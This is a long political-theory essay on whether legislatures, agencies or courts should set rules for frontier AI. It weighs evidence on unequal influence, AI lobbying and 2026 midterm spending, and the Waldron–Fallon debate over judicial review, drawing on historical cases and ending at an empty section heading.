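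The 53 to 47 split probably understates the gap in influence between affluent and middle-income Americans. The government made the proposed change on only about a third of the questions, which gave an advantage to whichever group opposed change. When the two groups disagreed, middle-income Americans opposed change more often. If, for illustration, they did so on 60% of the disputed questions and neither group had any influence, they would still have won about 53% of the time (0.6 × 2/3 + 0.4 × 1/3). Winning only 47% would then mean that something other than the advantage of opposing change favoured the affluent.

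Elkjær and Klitgaard's systematic review, *Economic Inequality and Political Responsiveness*, covers more than a thousand estimates from 25 studies. The estimates tend to show policy responding more to the better-off, but the size of the gap depends heavily on how researchers set up their models. The title of Persson and Sundell's later cross-national comparison, *The Rich Have a Slight Edge*, fairly describes the evidence on ordinary policy questions. Influence on these questions is unequal, but much less so than the headlines of 2014 suggested.

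### Unequal votes in the Senate

Population counts alone show that the Senate represents people unequally. Every state elects two senators, but at the 2020 census California had 39.5 million residents and Wyoming had 577,000, so a Wyoming resident had about 69 times a Californian's share of a senator. The 26 smallest states, with 17.6% of the population of the fifty states, elect a majority of the Senate.

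Blocking a bill takes even fewer people. Most bills need 60 Senate votes to end debate, so 41 senators can stop one. The 21 smallest states elect 42 senators and contain about 11% of the population. If each of those senators won by a bare majority, senators elected by less than 6% of the country could in principle block a bill.

It is less clear that this favours either side on AI. Small states do not vote as a bloc, since they include Vermont and Delaware as well as Wyoming and the Dakotas. Gold (2025), in *Pro-AI super PAC launches first candidate ads*, cites Pew polling in which almost identical shares of Republicans and Democrats were more concerned than excited about AI in daily life. The main effect is to make every bill easier to stop. Democrats will hold 56 seats in the new Senate, according to Lau and colleagues, so even if they all voted for an AI statute, they would still need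 four Republican votes to pass it under the current rules.

### Business and the agencies

Suppose Congress passed a short statute and left the details to an agency, which would invite public comment on its draft rule. In principle, this process is more open than a legislature's, because a citizen can comment without help from a lobbyist or senator.

In *A Bias Towards Business?* (2006), Jason and Susan Webb Yackee studied more than 30 federal rules from 1994 to 2001 and almost 1,700 comments on them. They compared each draft rule with its final version to see whether it had moved towards more or less regulation, and whether commenters had asked for that change. Final rules moved in the direction that business commenters wanted. Other commenters had no comparable effect, and the influence of business grew as its share of the comments rose.

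Much of the contact between agencies and outside groups takes place before there is a draft rule to comment on. Wagner, Barnes and Peters (2011) studied 90 federal rules on toxic air pollution and found that industry had, on average, about 170 times as many informal contacts with the agency as public-interest groups did. Daniel Carpenter and colleagues later studied the banking rules that followed the 2008 financial crisis and found that wealthier organisations were more likely to comment and more likely to get changes.

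None of this proves capture, in which an industry steers the public body that oversees it, at the public's expense. A company that tells an agency that a proposed test is impossible to run may be right, and its objection may improve the rule. But an agency that hears the industry's account of the facts a hundred times and a critic's once will have trouble telling when the company is wrong.

Some links between the AI industry and US agencies already give grounds for suspicion. *Generative Influence* (Tanglis and O'Grady, 2026) names two former members of the Federal Energy Regulatory Commission, which oversees the wholesale power markets that data centres depend on, who now work at consulting firms that represent or promote the data-centre industry. According to Lau and colleagues, *The New York Times* reported that Commerce Department agents spent months investigating Megaspeed, a Singapore-based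 customer of the chipmaker Nvidia, for suspected smuggling until Nvidia's lawyers contacted them, after which the case went to the Justice Department. A Commerce spokesman said the department had followed proper procedure. This sequence does not show that the lawyers caused the transfer, and Commerce put Megaspeed on its trade blacklist in November 2026. But few outsiders could have known about the contact when it happened, whereas anyone can look up a senator's vote.

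### Repeat players in court

A court system can favour large companies even when its judges are entirely fair. Marc Galanter's *Why the "Haves" Come Out Ahead* (1974) explains how by distinguishing "repeat players", who have many similar cases, from "one-shotters", who go to court once.

Suppose forty people sue a developer over similar injuries. The developer's lawyers can see all forty files and guess which cases might lead a judge to set a rule the company would dislike. They offer generous settlements in those cases and fight the ones where the evidence is weak or the victim was careless. A plaintiff who settles has probably chosen well, because she needs the money more than a precedent she will never use. After ten years, though, most published decisions come from disputes the company chose to fight.

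Stronger parties have a modest measured advantage on appeal. Wheeler and colleagues (1987) studied almost 6,000 decisions of 16 state supreme courts from 1870 to 1970 and found that the stronger party had an edge of about five percentage points. At the US Supreme Court, Epstein and Gulati (2022) found that business had won more than 60% of its cases under Chief Justice John Roberts, the highest rate in a century. Such figures can mislead in either direction, because the cases that reach a decision are not a random sample. For example, a company that settles the cases it expects to lose will win most of the others, even before judges who dislike it.

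Many American states elect their judges, which lets donors as well as voters influence who sits on the court. In West Virginia, the head of the coal company Massey Energy spent $3 million to help elect a new state supreme court justice while the company was preparing to appeal a $50 million verdict. The justice joined a 3–2 majority that overturned the verdict. In *Caperton v. Massey* (2009), the US Supreme Court held that he should have stepped aside. Kang and Shepherd (2011) found that, across the states, judges who received more money from business groups voted for business more often, but only where judges ran in partisan elections. The money may have changed votes, or business groups may have given to judges who already agreed with them.

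Juries come closer to equal influence than any of these bodies. Officials draw the names by lot, so every eligible citizen has roughly the same chance of serving, and lobbyists can't cultivate jurors in advance because no one knows who they will be. But fewer than 1% of federal civil cases reach a jury, because the parties settle, a judge dismisses the claim, or a contract sends the dispute to a private arbitrator. Lawyers who work for a share of the damages reduce the imbalance between plaintiffs and companies a little, since they pay the costs of the case themselves and, like the companies, litigate often.

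### Lobbying on AI

Tanglis and O'Grady, writing for the advocacy group Public Citizen, counted 3,570 people who lobbied the US federal government on AI at least once in 2025. That was 26% of all federal lobbyists, up from 11% in 2022. They searched disclosure filings for artificial intelligence, autonomous vehicles or data centres, so a lobbyist who raised AI once counts as much as one who worked on nothing else. Many lobbyists have several clients. Companies or their trade associations were the clients in 82% of the 6,110 lobbyist-client pairings, and unions, universities and advocacy groups made up the rest. An OpenSecrets analysis that Truthout published counted 774 organisations lobbying on AI, fewer than Public Citizen's 1,024.

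Spending on AI lobbying is harder to total. Bloomberg Government's *AI Influence Spending Booms, Signaling Monumental Clashes Ahead* puts outside lobbying firms' 2025 fees from AI-related work at almost $130 million. This figure excludes spending on companies' own lobbying staff, but it may include fees for other subjects on the same filings.

Spending rose again in 2026:

- Alphabet, Meta, Microsoft, Nvidia, Anthropic and OpenAI had 307 lobbyists between them in the first quarter, according to Fortune (2026). Congress has 535 voting members.
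- In the first half of the year, Anthropic spent $3.53 million and OpenAI $2.22 million, as PYMNTS's *AI Companies Ramp Up Lobbying Efforts Amid Pressure in DC* (2026) relays from the *Financial Times*.
- In the third quarter, Nvidia reported $2.15 million, Anthropic $2.11 million and OpenAI $1.53 million, a record for each. That comes to $5.79 million. Infobae's *OpenAI, Anthropic y Nvidia gastaron USD 7,5 millones en lobby en Washington* (2026) also gives a watchdog's higher total of $7.5 million, and explains that the companies use different accounting methods.

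These sums are small for companies of this size, and the newer developers are mostly catching up with older firms. Google regularly spends over $3 million a quarter on lobbying, according to UA.News' *OpenAI, Anthropic and Nvidia spent record sums on lobbying in the US*.

Corporate lobbyists also differ in what they want. The Recording Industry Association of America, which wants to keep its members' songs out of training data unless developers pay, spent more than $1 million on lobbying firms in 2025. Anthropic's lobbying in the second quarter of 2026 included AI safety standards, according to Axios' *Anthropic ramps up lobbying spending amid AI policy fights* (2026). When companies lobby on opposite sides of a bill, their influence can partly cancel out. People with no commercial interest in the outcome have nobody lobbying for them, and that group includes nearly everyone when the issue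 is catastrophic risk.

### Campaign money in the 2026 midterms

Two networks of political committees fought over AI policy in the 2026 elections. Leading the Future, whose donors include OpenAI president Greg Brockman and venture capitalists Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz, wants light federal rules in place of state laws. Public First wants stricter rules, but it also relies heavily on industry money. Scripps News' *AI interest groups pour tens of millions of dollars into 2026 election* reports that Anthropic had given half of the $80 million raised by Public First's fundraising arm.

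Leading the Future, on the industry's side, spent at least $54 million, and 41 of the 48 congressional candidates it backed (85%) won, with two races still undecided when NDTV Profit published *AI Safety Advocates Make Gains After $110 Million Midterm Fight*. Public First spent more than $63 million by its own figures, and 10 of its 17 candidates (59%) won. But many of Leading the Future's candidates were in safe seats and would have won anyway, and it lost most of its competitive races, according to WIRED reporting cited in Daily Caller News Foundation's *So Much For 'Leading The Future'*.

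Individual contests are more informative:

| Candidate | Outside AI money | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Alex Bores, sponsor of New York's AI law | $8 million against him from Leading the Future; $15 million for him from Public First | Lost the Democratic primary |
| Darline Graham, Republican senator, South Carolina | $4.8 million for her from Leading the Future's Republican arm and an allied committee | Lost a seat in a heavily Republican state |
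| Laurie Buckhout, Republican, North Carolina | More than $500,000 for her from Leading the Future | Won the primary, lost the general election |
| Jimmy Gomez, Democratic representative, California | More than $1 million against him from Guardrails Alliance, which wants tighter rules | Lost |
| Valerie Foushee, Democratic representative, North Carolina | More than $1.6 million for her from Public First | Narrowly won her primary |
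| Byron Donalds, Republican, Florida | More than $2 million for him from Leading the Future | Won the governorship, and came out for state AI rules |

The figures for Graham and Gomez come from *Two AI-linked committees spent $4.8 million backing Graham, who lost* (UA.News), and the figures for Foushee come from *Dems made Big Tech a foil* (Miller, Dahlkamp and Wendler).

Bores's side spent almost twice as much as its opponents and still lost, although his defeat is the standard example of what industry money can do. Attacks may work better than praise, or he might have lost anyway, and one race can't settle which. The Donalds case suggests a different limit on money's influence, because a committee can help elect a politician and still have no control over his opinions once voters care about the subject.

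Both networks concentrated on primaries. *AI Money Went Looking for Kingmaker Power in the Midterms* (HR NEWS, 2026) cites an analysis of election filings by The Intercept, which found that they put $50.7 million into primaries and only 5% of their direct spending into contested general-election races. Advertisements can have more influence in primaries because fewer people vote, the candidates are less familiar, and party labels don't help voters choose between them. In April, Fox News' *AI-backed super PAC expands into multiple GOP primaries after claiming early wins* reported that Leading the Future's candidates had won or reached run-offs in North Carolina, Texas and Illinois.

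A committee can also change legislators' behaviour without defeating many of them. If forty legislators watch one colleague face $8 million of hostile advertising, some may decide to work on something else. Nobody records the bills they then don't write, so election results alone will understate this kind of influence.

### What voters want

In September 2025, Gallup found that 80% of American adults thought the government should maintain rules for AI safety and data security even if that slowed development, according to Gold. Because the question mentioned slower development, the result is better evidence of support for rules than a poll that only asks whether safety is good. But it doesn't show which rules people want, or who should write them.

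Opposition to AI had hardened by election day, when two-thirds of voters said in NBC's exit poll that AI would do society more harm than good, NDTV Profit reports. Nazzaro and Frazin report in *Voters fiercely reject data centers* that 56% of voters called AI and data centres an important factor in their vote (23% "crucial" and 33% "major"), but that the economy, fuel prices, corruption and the state of democracy ranked higher.

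Much of this anger was about data centres. Voters approved 40 of 41 local measures to restrict them, and 65% of adults in an August survey opposed having one in their community. Talking Points Memo's *Backlash Against Data Centers Helped Democrats Win the Midterms*, by the researchers who ran that survey, reports the reasons people gave in their own words. The environment was the most common, at 28%, while only 13% expressed a broad distrust of AI and its industry. A legislator who takes the 2026 results as a mandate to regulate model weights or incident reports is therefore guessing, although the Gallup figure suggests that such rules would not go against public opinion.

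Elections also bundle many issues into one vote. CBS News' *Data centers were not winners in the 2026 elections* reports that most Republicans in the network's exit poll opposed a new data centre in their area but voted Republican anyway. A party can ignore its own voters on AI for a long time if they care more about other issues.

### Where industry won and where it lost

California's legislature passed an AI safety bill, SB 1047, by wide margins in August 2024, but Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it in September. State Senator Scott Wiener's bill would have made developers of models that cost more than $100 million to train take reasonable care against catastrophic harm, keep the ability to shut a model down and hire outside auditors. OpenAI, Google, Meta and Andreessen Horowitz opposed it, as did several Democratic members of Congress and some well-known AI researchers. Newsom argued that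 a law aimed only at the largest models could give the public a false sense of security. A two-thirds vote in each house could have overridden the veto, but the legislature has not overridden a governor in more than forty years.

Outsiders cannot know whether the companies, the researchers or his own judgement led Newsom to veto SB 1047. A year later he signed SB 53, a narrower bill from the same senator, Scott Wiener, with no shutdown requirement and no compulsory audits. In November 2026 voters elected Wiener to Congress, along with Manny Rutinel, who helped design Colorado's AI law.

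These defeats suggest that industry money alone does not decide outcomes. The companies also failed to get Congress to bar state AI rules, according to Fakti.bg's *AI firms spend record amounts on lobbying in US*. Broadband Breakfast's *AI Preemption Debate In Congress's Hands* (2026) reports that the Senate rejected one such proposal 99 to 1 and that technology firms were still lobbying for a national standard in May 2026.

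The record better supports a narrower claim, that money is much more effective at stopping laws than at passing them. The companies needed both houses of Congress and the president to displace state rules, while their allies needed only one of the three, or 41 senators, to prevent a federal safety statute. The obstacles that kept the companies from displacing state laws have also protected them from federal ones. After the midterms, Leading the Future's spokesman reminded his opponents that AI regulation needs 60 votes in the Senate.

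SB 53 and New York's law are hard to reconcile with the claim, since both passed despite opposition from parts of the industry. California and New York have no 60-vote rule, and many voters had begun to notice the issue. Money seems to have the most influence when a decision can be blocked at several points and few people are watching.

### Signs that a legislature is failing

Waldron asks for reasonable fairness, so one bad law or one expensive primary does not make a legislature fail his first assumption. These signs are worth checking together, along with whether an agency or a court would do better on each.

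1. *Proposals that large majorities support die year after year, without a recorded vote.* Congress's record on AI comes close to this. An agency can help only if an older statute already gives it the power. A court can compensate someone who has suffered harm, but it cannot order every developer to test its models.
2. *When rich and middle-income citizens disagree, the rich nearly always win.* The American evidence points to an edge, and a larger one over the poor. Agencies look no fairer, to judge by the comments that change their rules. Appeal courts may be slightly fairer in the cases they decide, but the decided cases leave out everyone who settled or could not sue.
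3. *A small part of the population can control a chamber.* This is plainly true of the Senate. But the Senate also confirms federal judges and the heads of most agencies, so moving a decision to either of them does not escape the problem. State legislatures, whose districts must have roughly equal populations, are a better alternative on this point.
4. *Legislators hear almost entirely from one side.* Companies dominate AI lobbying, although they disagree with one another. The imbalance may well be worse at an agency, where fewer journalists are watching. A court does better for one injured person, because the judge must hear her, provided that she can find a lawyer.
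5. *Legislators who offend an industry lose their seats, and the others go quiet.* Bores lost, but Wiener and Rutinel won, so the threat is real without being reliable. Federal judges hold office for life and need not worry about it. Elected judges do, and a president who depends on the same donors can dismiss many agency heads.
6. *The fault survives elections in which voters object to it.* The Congress that meets in January 2027 will be a test for AI. If its members hold recorded votes on safety rules, citizens will have begun to repair the legislature themselves. If several more elections change nothing, there will be a better case for moving particular decisions elsewhere, but only to a body that does better on the signs above.

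## Reading the record on which institution protects rights

Fallon's defence of strong judicial review works only if courts reduce violations of rights. One test would be to compare how well countries with and without judicial review treat people, allowing for the countries' other differences. *In Defense of Judicial Review* names two obstacles: researchers can't easily separate the effect of courts from everything else about a country, and they have no agreed list of rights to score countries against.

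The effect of courts on rights is hard to isolate because countries choose which courts to have. A government that already means to respect rights gives up little by creating an independent court, so its respect for rights may be why the court exists. Ran Hirschl proposed another motive in *Towards Juristocracy* (2004), arguing that political elites who fear losing elections hand power to judges to protect their policies from the next majority.

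The scores are also inconsistent across years and countries. Researchers usually score governments using the annual reports of Amnesty International and the US State Department. Christopher Fariss argued in 2014 that these monitors had become stricter over the decades, so that the same conduct earned a worse score in 2010 than in 1980. Open countries also leave better records of their abuses than closed ones.

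The lack of an agreed list matters most for contested rights. Fallon quotes the constitutional scholar Frederick Schauer as saying that Britain, New Zealand, the Netherlands, Sweden and France do well without American-style judicial review but give less protection to criminal defendants, irresponsible newspapers and speakers such as Nazis. Someone who thinks a ban on Nazi marches protects people will count the weaker protection for Nazi speakers in these countries' favour. Comparative studies avoid this problem by concentrating on abuses that hardly anyone defends in public, such as torture and political killings. But Waldron's argument is about rights on which decent people disagree, so the best data are least relevant to it.

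*In Defense of Judicial Review* compares legislators' and judges' incentives instead of their results. In one early survey, about 90% of Americans supported free speech whatever a person's views. Later, when the General Social Survey asked about particular speakers, 80% would have let a socialist speak in public but only 43% an anti-American Muslim. Legislators need the votes of people with these views, while federal judges don't. Barbara Gamble's study of three decades of ballot measures found that voters approved more than three-quarters of those that restricted civil rights, compared with a third of all substantive measures. This is good evidence that majorities can threaten unpopular people, but weaker evidence against legislatures, because ballot measures bypass them and the same research finds political elites more tolerant than the general public.

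### The Supreme Court and national majorities

Studying one country over time removes some of these difficulties. Dahl asked in *Decision-Making in a Democracy* (1957) whether the US Supreme Court had protected minorities from national majorities. He counted 78 cases in the Court's first 167 years in which it had struck down provisions of federal law. He had no opinion polls for most of that time, so he treated a majority in both houses of Congress plus the president's approval as a stand-in for a national majority.

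In 40 of the cases, the Court acted more than four years after the law passed, when the majority behind it might have lost power. In the other 38, the majority was probably still in place. Dahl judged that 23 of these concerned major policies, and in 17 of the 23 Congress and the president eventually got the policy they wanted. He attributed this to appointments, since a seat on the Court had fallen vacant every 22 months on average and presidents seldom appoint their opponents.

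The content of the rulings counted against the Court even more than the number that Congress reversed. Up to 1957, the Court had never struck down a federal law for violating the First Amendment, which protects speech, religion and the press. Dahl found fewer than ten cases in which it had defended other basic liberties, such as those of people accused of crimes, and about fifteen in which it had protected a privileged group at the expense of a weaker one: slaveholders against slaves, white people against Black people, and property owners against workers.

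Dahl's study has serious gaps. His count excludes state laws, and so omits *Brown v. Board of Education* (1954), the ruling against segregated schools. He decided for himself which policies were major. The Supreme Court began to strike down federal laws on free-speech grounds in 1965, eight years after he wrote.

The fullest count now is by Keith Whittington, a political scientist. His dataset covers 1,308 cases in which the US Supreme Court reviewed whether a federal law was constitutional, from the Court's founding to its 2017–18 term (Whittington 2022). The Court upheld the law in 963 cases and struck it down or narrowed it in 345, or about 26% (Levinson 2020). Whittington found that the Court was more likely to uphold a law than strike it down even in its most active periods, according to The American Interest's *Repugnant Laws* (2020). But he also wrote for Reason that it had limited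 Congress far more often than scholars had recognised.

We can't tell from a rate of 26% whether the Court was right in those cases, but the rate does weaken Dahl's picture of a Court that mostly goes along with the governing coalition. Levinson explains that a coalition's members often vote for a bill out of loyalty or in exchange for favours, so judges who share the coalition's general outlook can strike down a recent law without much risk of a fight.

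Dahl's finding that Congress won 17 of 23 contests with the Court offers little reassurance to supporters of a federal AI statute. Congress won by passing new laws or waiting for new justices, and both have become harder. A replacement statute would need 60 votes in the Senate, and a president can serve a full term without appointing anyone to the Court, as Jimmy Carter did. The *Citizens United* ruling on campaign money has stood since 2010, although Levinson reports that roughly 90% of those polled opposed it.

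### Southern schools before and after 1964

*Brown* is the case that defenders of judicial review cite most. In *The Hollow Hope* (1991), the political scientist Gerald Rosenberg asked what it changed. He tracked the share of Black pupils in the eleven states of the old Confederacy who attended school with any white pupils:

| School year | Share of Southern Black pupils in school with white pupils |
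|---|---|
| 1954–55 | 0.001% |
| 1960–61 | 0.16% |
| 1963–64 | 1.2% |
| 1964–65 | 2.3% |
| 1966–67 | 16.9% |
| 1968–69 | 32.0% |
| 1970–71 | 85.9% |
| 1972–73 | 91.3% |

*Southern Schools*, by Frankenberg, Siegel-Hawley and colleagues, reports that 98% of Black students in the South were still in all-Black schools when Congress passed the Civil Rights Act of 1964, ten years after *Brown v. Board of Education*. The Act banned discrimination in any district that took federal money and let the Justice Department sue. A year later Congress greatly increased federal spending on schools, which gave districts more to lose. Rosenberg concluded that courts can seldom produce social change without help from the other branches.

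His own figures show a larger role for the courts than that suggests. The biggest jump, from 32% to 86%, came after two more Supreme Court rulings. The first, in 1968, required desegregation plans that worked, and the second, in 1969, required them immediately. In the border states, where more officials were willing to comply, over half of Black pupils were in school with white pupils before Congress acted. *Brown* may also have helped bring about the Act. The legal historian Michael Klarman argues that the ruling provoked a backlash in the South, Southern officials attacked civil rights demonstrators, and the violence moved Congress to legislate. On this account, the Court helped mainly by provoking its opponents, which nobody could have planned. The gains in schools were not secure either, and the Economic Policy Institute reports that integration later stalled.

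Waldron concludes that strong legislation was needed in the end, and that the contest was less between courts and legislatures than between federal and state institutions. That seems right about how segregation ended, but it doesn't address why Congress took so long. Southern senators had blocked civil rights bills for decades, and most Black people in the Deep South could not vote. Klarman notes that 6.7% of eligible Black residents in Mississippi were registered in 1964. A legislature elected this way doesn't meet Waldron's first assumption, and for ten years the Court was the only national institution that had condemned segregated schools outright.

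### Constitutions and repression around the world

Cross-country studies mostly measure cruder abuses than segregation. In *Is the Law a Mere Parchment Barrier to Human Rights Abuse?* (2009), Linda Camp Keith, Neal Tate and Steven Poe compared constitutional texts with countries' scores on a five-point scale of political imprisonment, torture, disappearances and killings. Their data were worldwide and covered roughly two decades from the 1970s. After controlling for wealth, war and democracy, they reported that some provisions, including guarantees of judicial independence, were associated with less repression. Frank Cross had found in 1999 that independent courts were associated with greater political freedom, a result that Fallon cites.

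Adam Chilton and Mila Versteeg were more sceptical. In *Do Constitutional Rights Make a Difference?* (2016), they compared rights that people exercise through organisations, such as forming a union, a party or a church, with rights that people exercise alone, such as free expression. They used data from most of the world's countries and several statistical methods to account for the possibility that countries adopting a right were already improving. Governments respected the organisational rights more once a constitution included them, but Chilton and Versteeg found no such effect for individual rights. They suggest that a union or a church has members, money and a reason to fight back, all of which a lone speaker lacks. In a 2018 article on the limits of courts, they also reported that governments with independent courts were no more likely to respect the rights in their constitutions.

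That result does not necessarily contradict the one from Keith, Tate and Poe, because the two teams measured different things. A country's courts may restrain its police without making the government honour every promise in its constitution. Both results are correlations, and independent courts are most common in countries that also have a free press and competitive elections.

Since 2020, researchers have turned to the survival of democracy itself. In *How Democracies Prevail*, Vanessa Boese and colleagues (2021) studied whether democracies since 1900 began to decline and, if they did, whether they avoided collapse. Only about one in five of those that began to decline avoided it. Strong judicial constraints on the executive were associated with better chances at both stages, and national wealth with better chances only at the first. However, leaders who plan to dismantle a democracy often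 attack the courts early, so weak courts may be partly a symptom of decline. The measure of judicial constraints also includes whether the government obeys the courts and the constitution, but not whether judges can strike down statutes. The study therefore supports independent courts but provides little evidence about strong review.

Strong judicial review can even help a leader who has captured the court. The constitutional scholars Rosalind Dixon and David Landau call this "abusive judicial review". In El Salvador, President Nayib Bukele's allies in the legislature dismissed the judges of the constitutional chamber in May 2021 and appointed replacements. Four months later the new judges ruled that Bukele could run for a second consecutive term, although most lawyers had read the constitution as forbidding it.

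### Countries where the legislature can answer back

Britain has weak review but doesn't seem to protect rights visibly worse than countries with strong review, which suggests that strong review isn't essential. Its courts made fewer than fifty declarations of incompatibility in roughly the first quarter-century of the Human Rights Act. Higher courts overturned about ten, and ministers or Parliament changed the law after most of the others. In December 2004 the country's highest court declared that a statute allowing the indefinite detention of foreign terrorism suspects without trial violated their rights. Parliament replaced the scheme within three months, though with restrictive "control orders", and the men stayed locked up in the meantime.

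Giving legislatures the last word on rights works worst for people whom voters dislike. A Scottish court declared in 2007 that Britain's ban on prisoners voting breached their rights, and ten years later ministers offered only minor changes. New Zealand's Parliament took the vote away from all sentenced prisoners in 2010. After the courts declared this inconsistent with the Bill of Rights, Parliament restored the vote in 2020 to those serving less than three years. In 2025 a later government announced that it would bring back the full ban. Canadian courts can strike down statutes, but legislatures can override many of their rulings for five years at a time. Quebec used this power in advance to protect a 2019 law that bars teachers, police officers and some other public employees from wearing religious symbols at work. The law applies to every religion, but Muslim women who wear headscarves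 are among those it affects most.

These examples fit the incentives that *In Defense of Judicial Review* describes. A legislature usually responds to a court's warning unless the people who would benefit are both few and unpopular. In those cases, strong review could make a real difference.

Courts do less for people who need a government to act. Hirschl studied Canada, New Zealand, Israel and South Africa after they adopted bills of rights. According to Fallon's summary, he found that their courts widened free expression, privacy and formal equality but did almost nothing for economic equality, and sometimes shielded businesses from regulation and redistribution. South Africa is a partial exception, since its Constitutional Court ordered the government in 2002 to supply a drug that reduces mother-to-child transmission of HIV.

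### When statutes restrained employers

American labour law is a closer parallel to AI regulation than any of this, because legislatures were trying to restrain private economic power. The 170 labour statutes that Waldron cites, which courts struck down between 1880 and 1935, come from lists compiled by the legal historian William Forbath. In *Lochner v. New York* (1905), the Supreme Court struck down a law limiting bakers to ten hours a day and sixty hours a week. In 1923 it struck down a minimum wage for women in Washington, DC. The judges believed they were protecting the right of workers and employers to agree on their own terms.

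The count of 170 leaves out the many labour laws that courts upheld in those years, including Oregon's limits on working hours, so it doesn't measure how likely a given statute was to be struck down. It may still understate the courts' effect. Forbath argued that repeated defeats in court persuaded union leaders to stop seeking legislation and rely on bargaining instead, and the laws they would otherwise have sought can't be counted.

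The courts' objections were sometimes fundamental. On 24 March 1911, New York's highest court struck down a compulsory workers' compensation law. The judges held that making employers pay for accidents that were not their fault took their property without due process. The next day a fire at the Triangle Waist Company's factory in Manhattan killed 146 people. The compensation law covered only especially dangerous trades and would not have helped the victims' families, but the fire gave reformers much wider support. New York amended its constitution in 1913 and passed a new law, which the US Supreme Court upheld in 1917.

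Restricting child labour took far longer. In 1916 Congress banned interstate trade in the products of factories that employed children under 14, or that worked 14- and 15-year-olds for more than eight hours a day. The Supreme Court struck the law down by five votes to four in *Hammer v. Dagenhart* (1918). Congress then put a 10% tax on the profits of companies that used child labour, and the Court struck that down in 1922. Too few states ratified a constitutional amendment proposed in 1924. In 1938 Congress passed another ban, and the Court upheld it in *United States v. Darby* (1941), 23 years after its first ruling.

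Dahl considered the fight over child labour the most effective the Court had ever put up against legislators, and he traced it to a single appointment. President Woodrow Wilson signed the 1916 law, but one of his own appointees, James McReynolds, was among the five justices who struck it down. *Hammer* was formally about the limits of federal power, not about rights, and states could still ban child labour themselves, as many did. The case therefore shows the harm of giving judges the last word more than the harm of rights-based review. That harm could be greater for a law on frontier AI, since a statute that took effect twenty years late would describe systems no longer in use.

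### Why two vetoes might be better than one

Fallon knows about *Lochner* and still thinks a second veto is worth having, even if courts are no better than legislatures at identifying rights. He argues that a government can make two kinds of mistake that are not equally bad. It can violate a right, or it can give up a harmless law because someone wrongly believed the law violated one. If violations are much worse, a society should let either institution stop a law, even though this produces more mistakes overall. Criminal trials work this way, because acquitting several guilty people seems better than convicting one innocent person.

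To illustrate the trade-off, suppose a legislature considers 100 bills, 20 of which would violate rights. It judges each bill correctly 80% of the time and passes those it believes are harmless. A court then reviews the bills that pass, also with 80% accuracy, and its mistakes are independent of the legislature's.

| | Legislature alone | Legislature and court |
|---|---|---|
| Laws in force that violate rights | 4 | 0.8 |
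| Harmless laws lost | 16 | 28.8 |
| All mistakes | 20 | 29.6 |

The court removes 80% of the four bad laws, or 3.2, but it also removes 20% of the 64 harmless ones, or 12.8. Total mistakes rise by almost half. Because the court removes four harmless laws for every bad one, review is still worthwhile if one violation is more than four times as bad as one lost law.

Fallon's argument depends on three conditions, which he states. The first is that courts have a perspective of their own, which they might get from seeing how a law affects a particular person and from their training in how earlier generations understood rights. If judges overlook the same things as legislators, a court might strike down only one of the four bad laws and still strike down 12.8 harmless ones. It would then be worth having only if a rights violation were almost thirteen times as bad as the loss of a harmless law.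 The other two conditions are that passing laws endangers rights more than failing to pass them, and that some rights matter more than others, including the majority's claim to govern itself.

The example also supports judicial caution. If the court struck down a law only when the violation was clear, it might remove two of the four bad laws and only two of the 64 harmless ones. Review would then be worthwhile if a violation was even slightly worse than losing a harmless law. Fallon says that deferential review fits his argument better than the traditional claim that judges understand rights best.

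### When the statute is the protection

The argument changes when the main danger comes from a private company. Fallon treats the loss of a law as fairly small, such as the public going without a useful policy. But a law that makes developers guard a model that could help someone build a weapon may protect people's lives, so a court that wrongly strikes it down leaves them exposed.

If a violation of rights does 10 units of harm and losing an ordinary law does 1, review is clearly worth having in the table's example. The court prevents 32 units of harm by stopping 3.2 violations, and causes 12.8 units by blocking 12.8 harmless laws. But some of the blocked laws might have protected people from serious private harm, so that losing one of them also does 10 units of harm. If one in six is of this kind, the harm from lost laws rises to 12.8 × (5/6 × 1 + 1/6 × 10) = 32 units, which equals the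 benefit. With any larger share, review does more harm than good.

Fallon accepts the principle. He writes that his argument doesn't support judicial review when a legislature protects one group's rights without threatening another's fundamental rights, or when fundamental rights conflict so that more protection for one means less for the other. In such a conflict, he would have the court either end its review or give a ruling that the legislature can override. He adds that economic regulation like that in *Lochner* doesn't usually threaten a fundamental right. Most testing, security and reporting duties for frontier developers look like this kind of regulation, though a duty to publish is more arguable because it involves speech.

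American courts can't make up for a missing law. The US Supreme Court held in 1989 that the Constitution's guarantee of due process generally does not entitle people to government protection from private violence. Some European courts have gone further. Germany's Constitutional Court held in 2021 that part of a climate statute was unconstitutional because it did too little after 2030, and the European Court of Human Rights ruled against Switzerland in 2024 for failing to protect its residents from climate change. Judges in such systems can rule against a legislature for doing too little as well as for going too far, but the legislature still has to write the rules.

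A safety statute can also contain a provision that threatens rights. For example, one might require developers to test their models for weapons knowledge and also to send any user's conversations to the police on request. Fallon's argument would support close judicial review of the second duty and hardly any of the first. Judges can often strike down one clause and leave the rest in force.

### Whether developers need protection from the majority

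A developer that lost in the legislature might say that the majority had tyrannised it. Waldron thinks people use this phrase too loosely, and he distinguishes two ways of being in a minority. A *decisional* minority consists of those who voted for the losing side, while a *topical* minority consists of those whose rights the decision is about. A man who supports abortion rights and loses a vote on abortion belongs only to the decisional minority, because the vote was not about his own rights.

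Waldron argues that losing a vote isn't tyranny, even for someone who belongs to both the minority that lost the vote and the minority whose rights are at stake, because people can be wrong about which rights they have. A decision is tyrannical only if it really is unjust to the people it concerns. Everyone should worry when the same people make up both minorities, as when white legislators vote for white privilege and Black legislators vote against it. But on abortion and affirmative action, he notes, members of the most affected groups are on both sides.

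Under a law on frontier AI, the developers are the topical minority. But they are not all on the losing side, since Anthropic has paid for campaigns in favour of stricter rules while OpenAI's president has paid for campaigns against them. And if a model can cause mass casualties, the members of the public it might kill are at least as much the topic of the law as the company that trained it.

Waldron also asks where sympathy for a minority is strongest. Judges can help an unpopular group if political elites care about it more than ordinary people do, because judges can act on that sympathy without fearing the voters. An industry lawyer might apply this argument to AI developers, who are now fairly unpopular. But the political scientists Anne Schneider and Helen Ingram, on whose work *In Defense of Judicial Review* draws, argued in 1993 that officials treat groups according to their power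 as well as their public image. Weak, disliked groups, such as criminals, get real punishments, while powerful, disliked groups tend to get burdens that look severe but do little, along with benefits that few people notice. Frontier developers have much more reason to expect the second kind of treatment, which is a problem for the public rather than the company.

A hostile legislature could still pass a law that courts should strike down, such as one that named a developer and punished it without a trial. The US Constitution forbids such laws, called bills of attainder, and in 1946 the Supreme Court struck down one that cut off the salaries of three named officials whom Congress considered subversive. A rule like this protects companies as well as people, and judges can apply it without deciding how dangerous AI is.

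### From governments to companies

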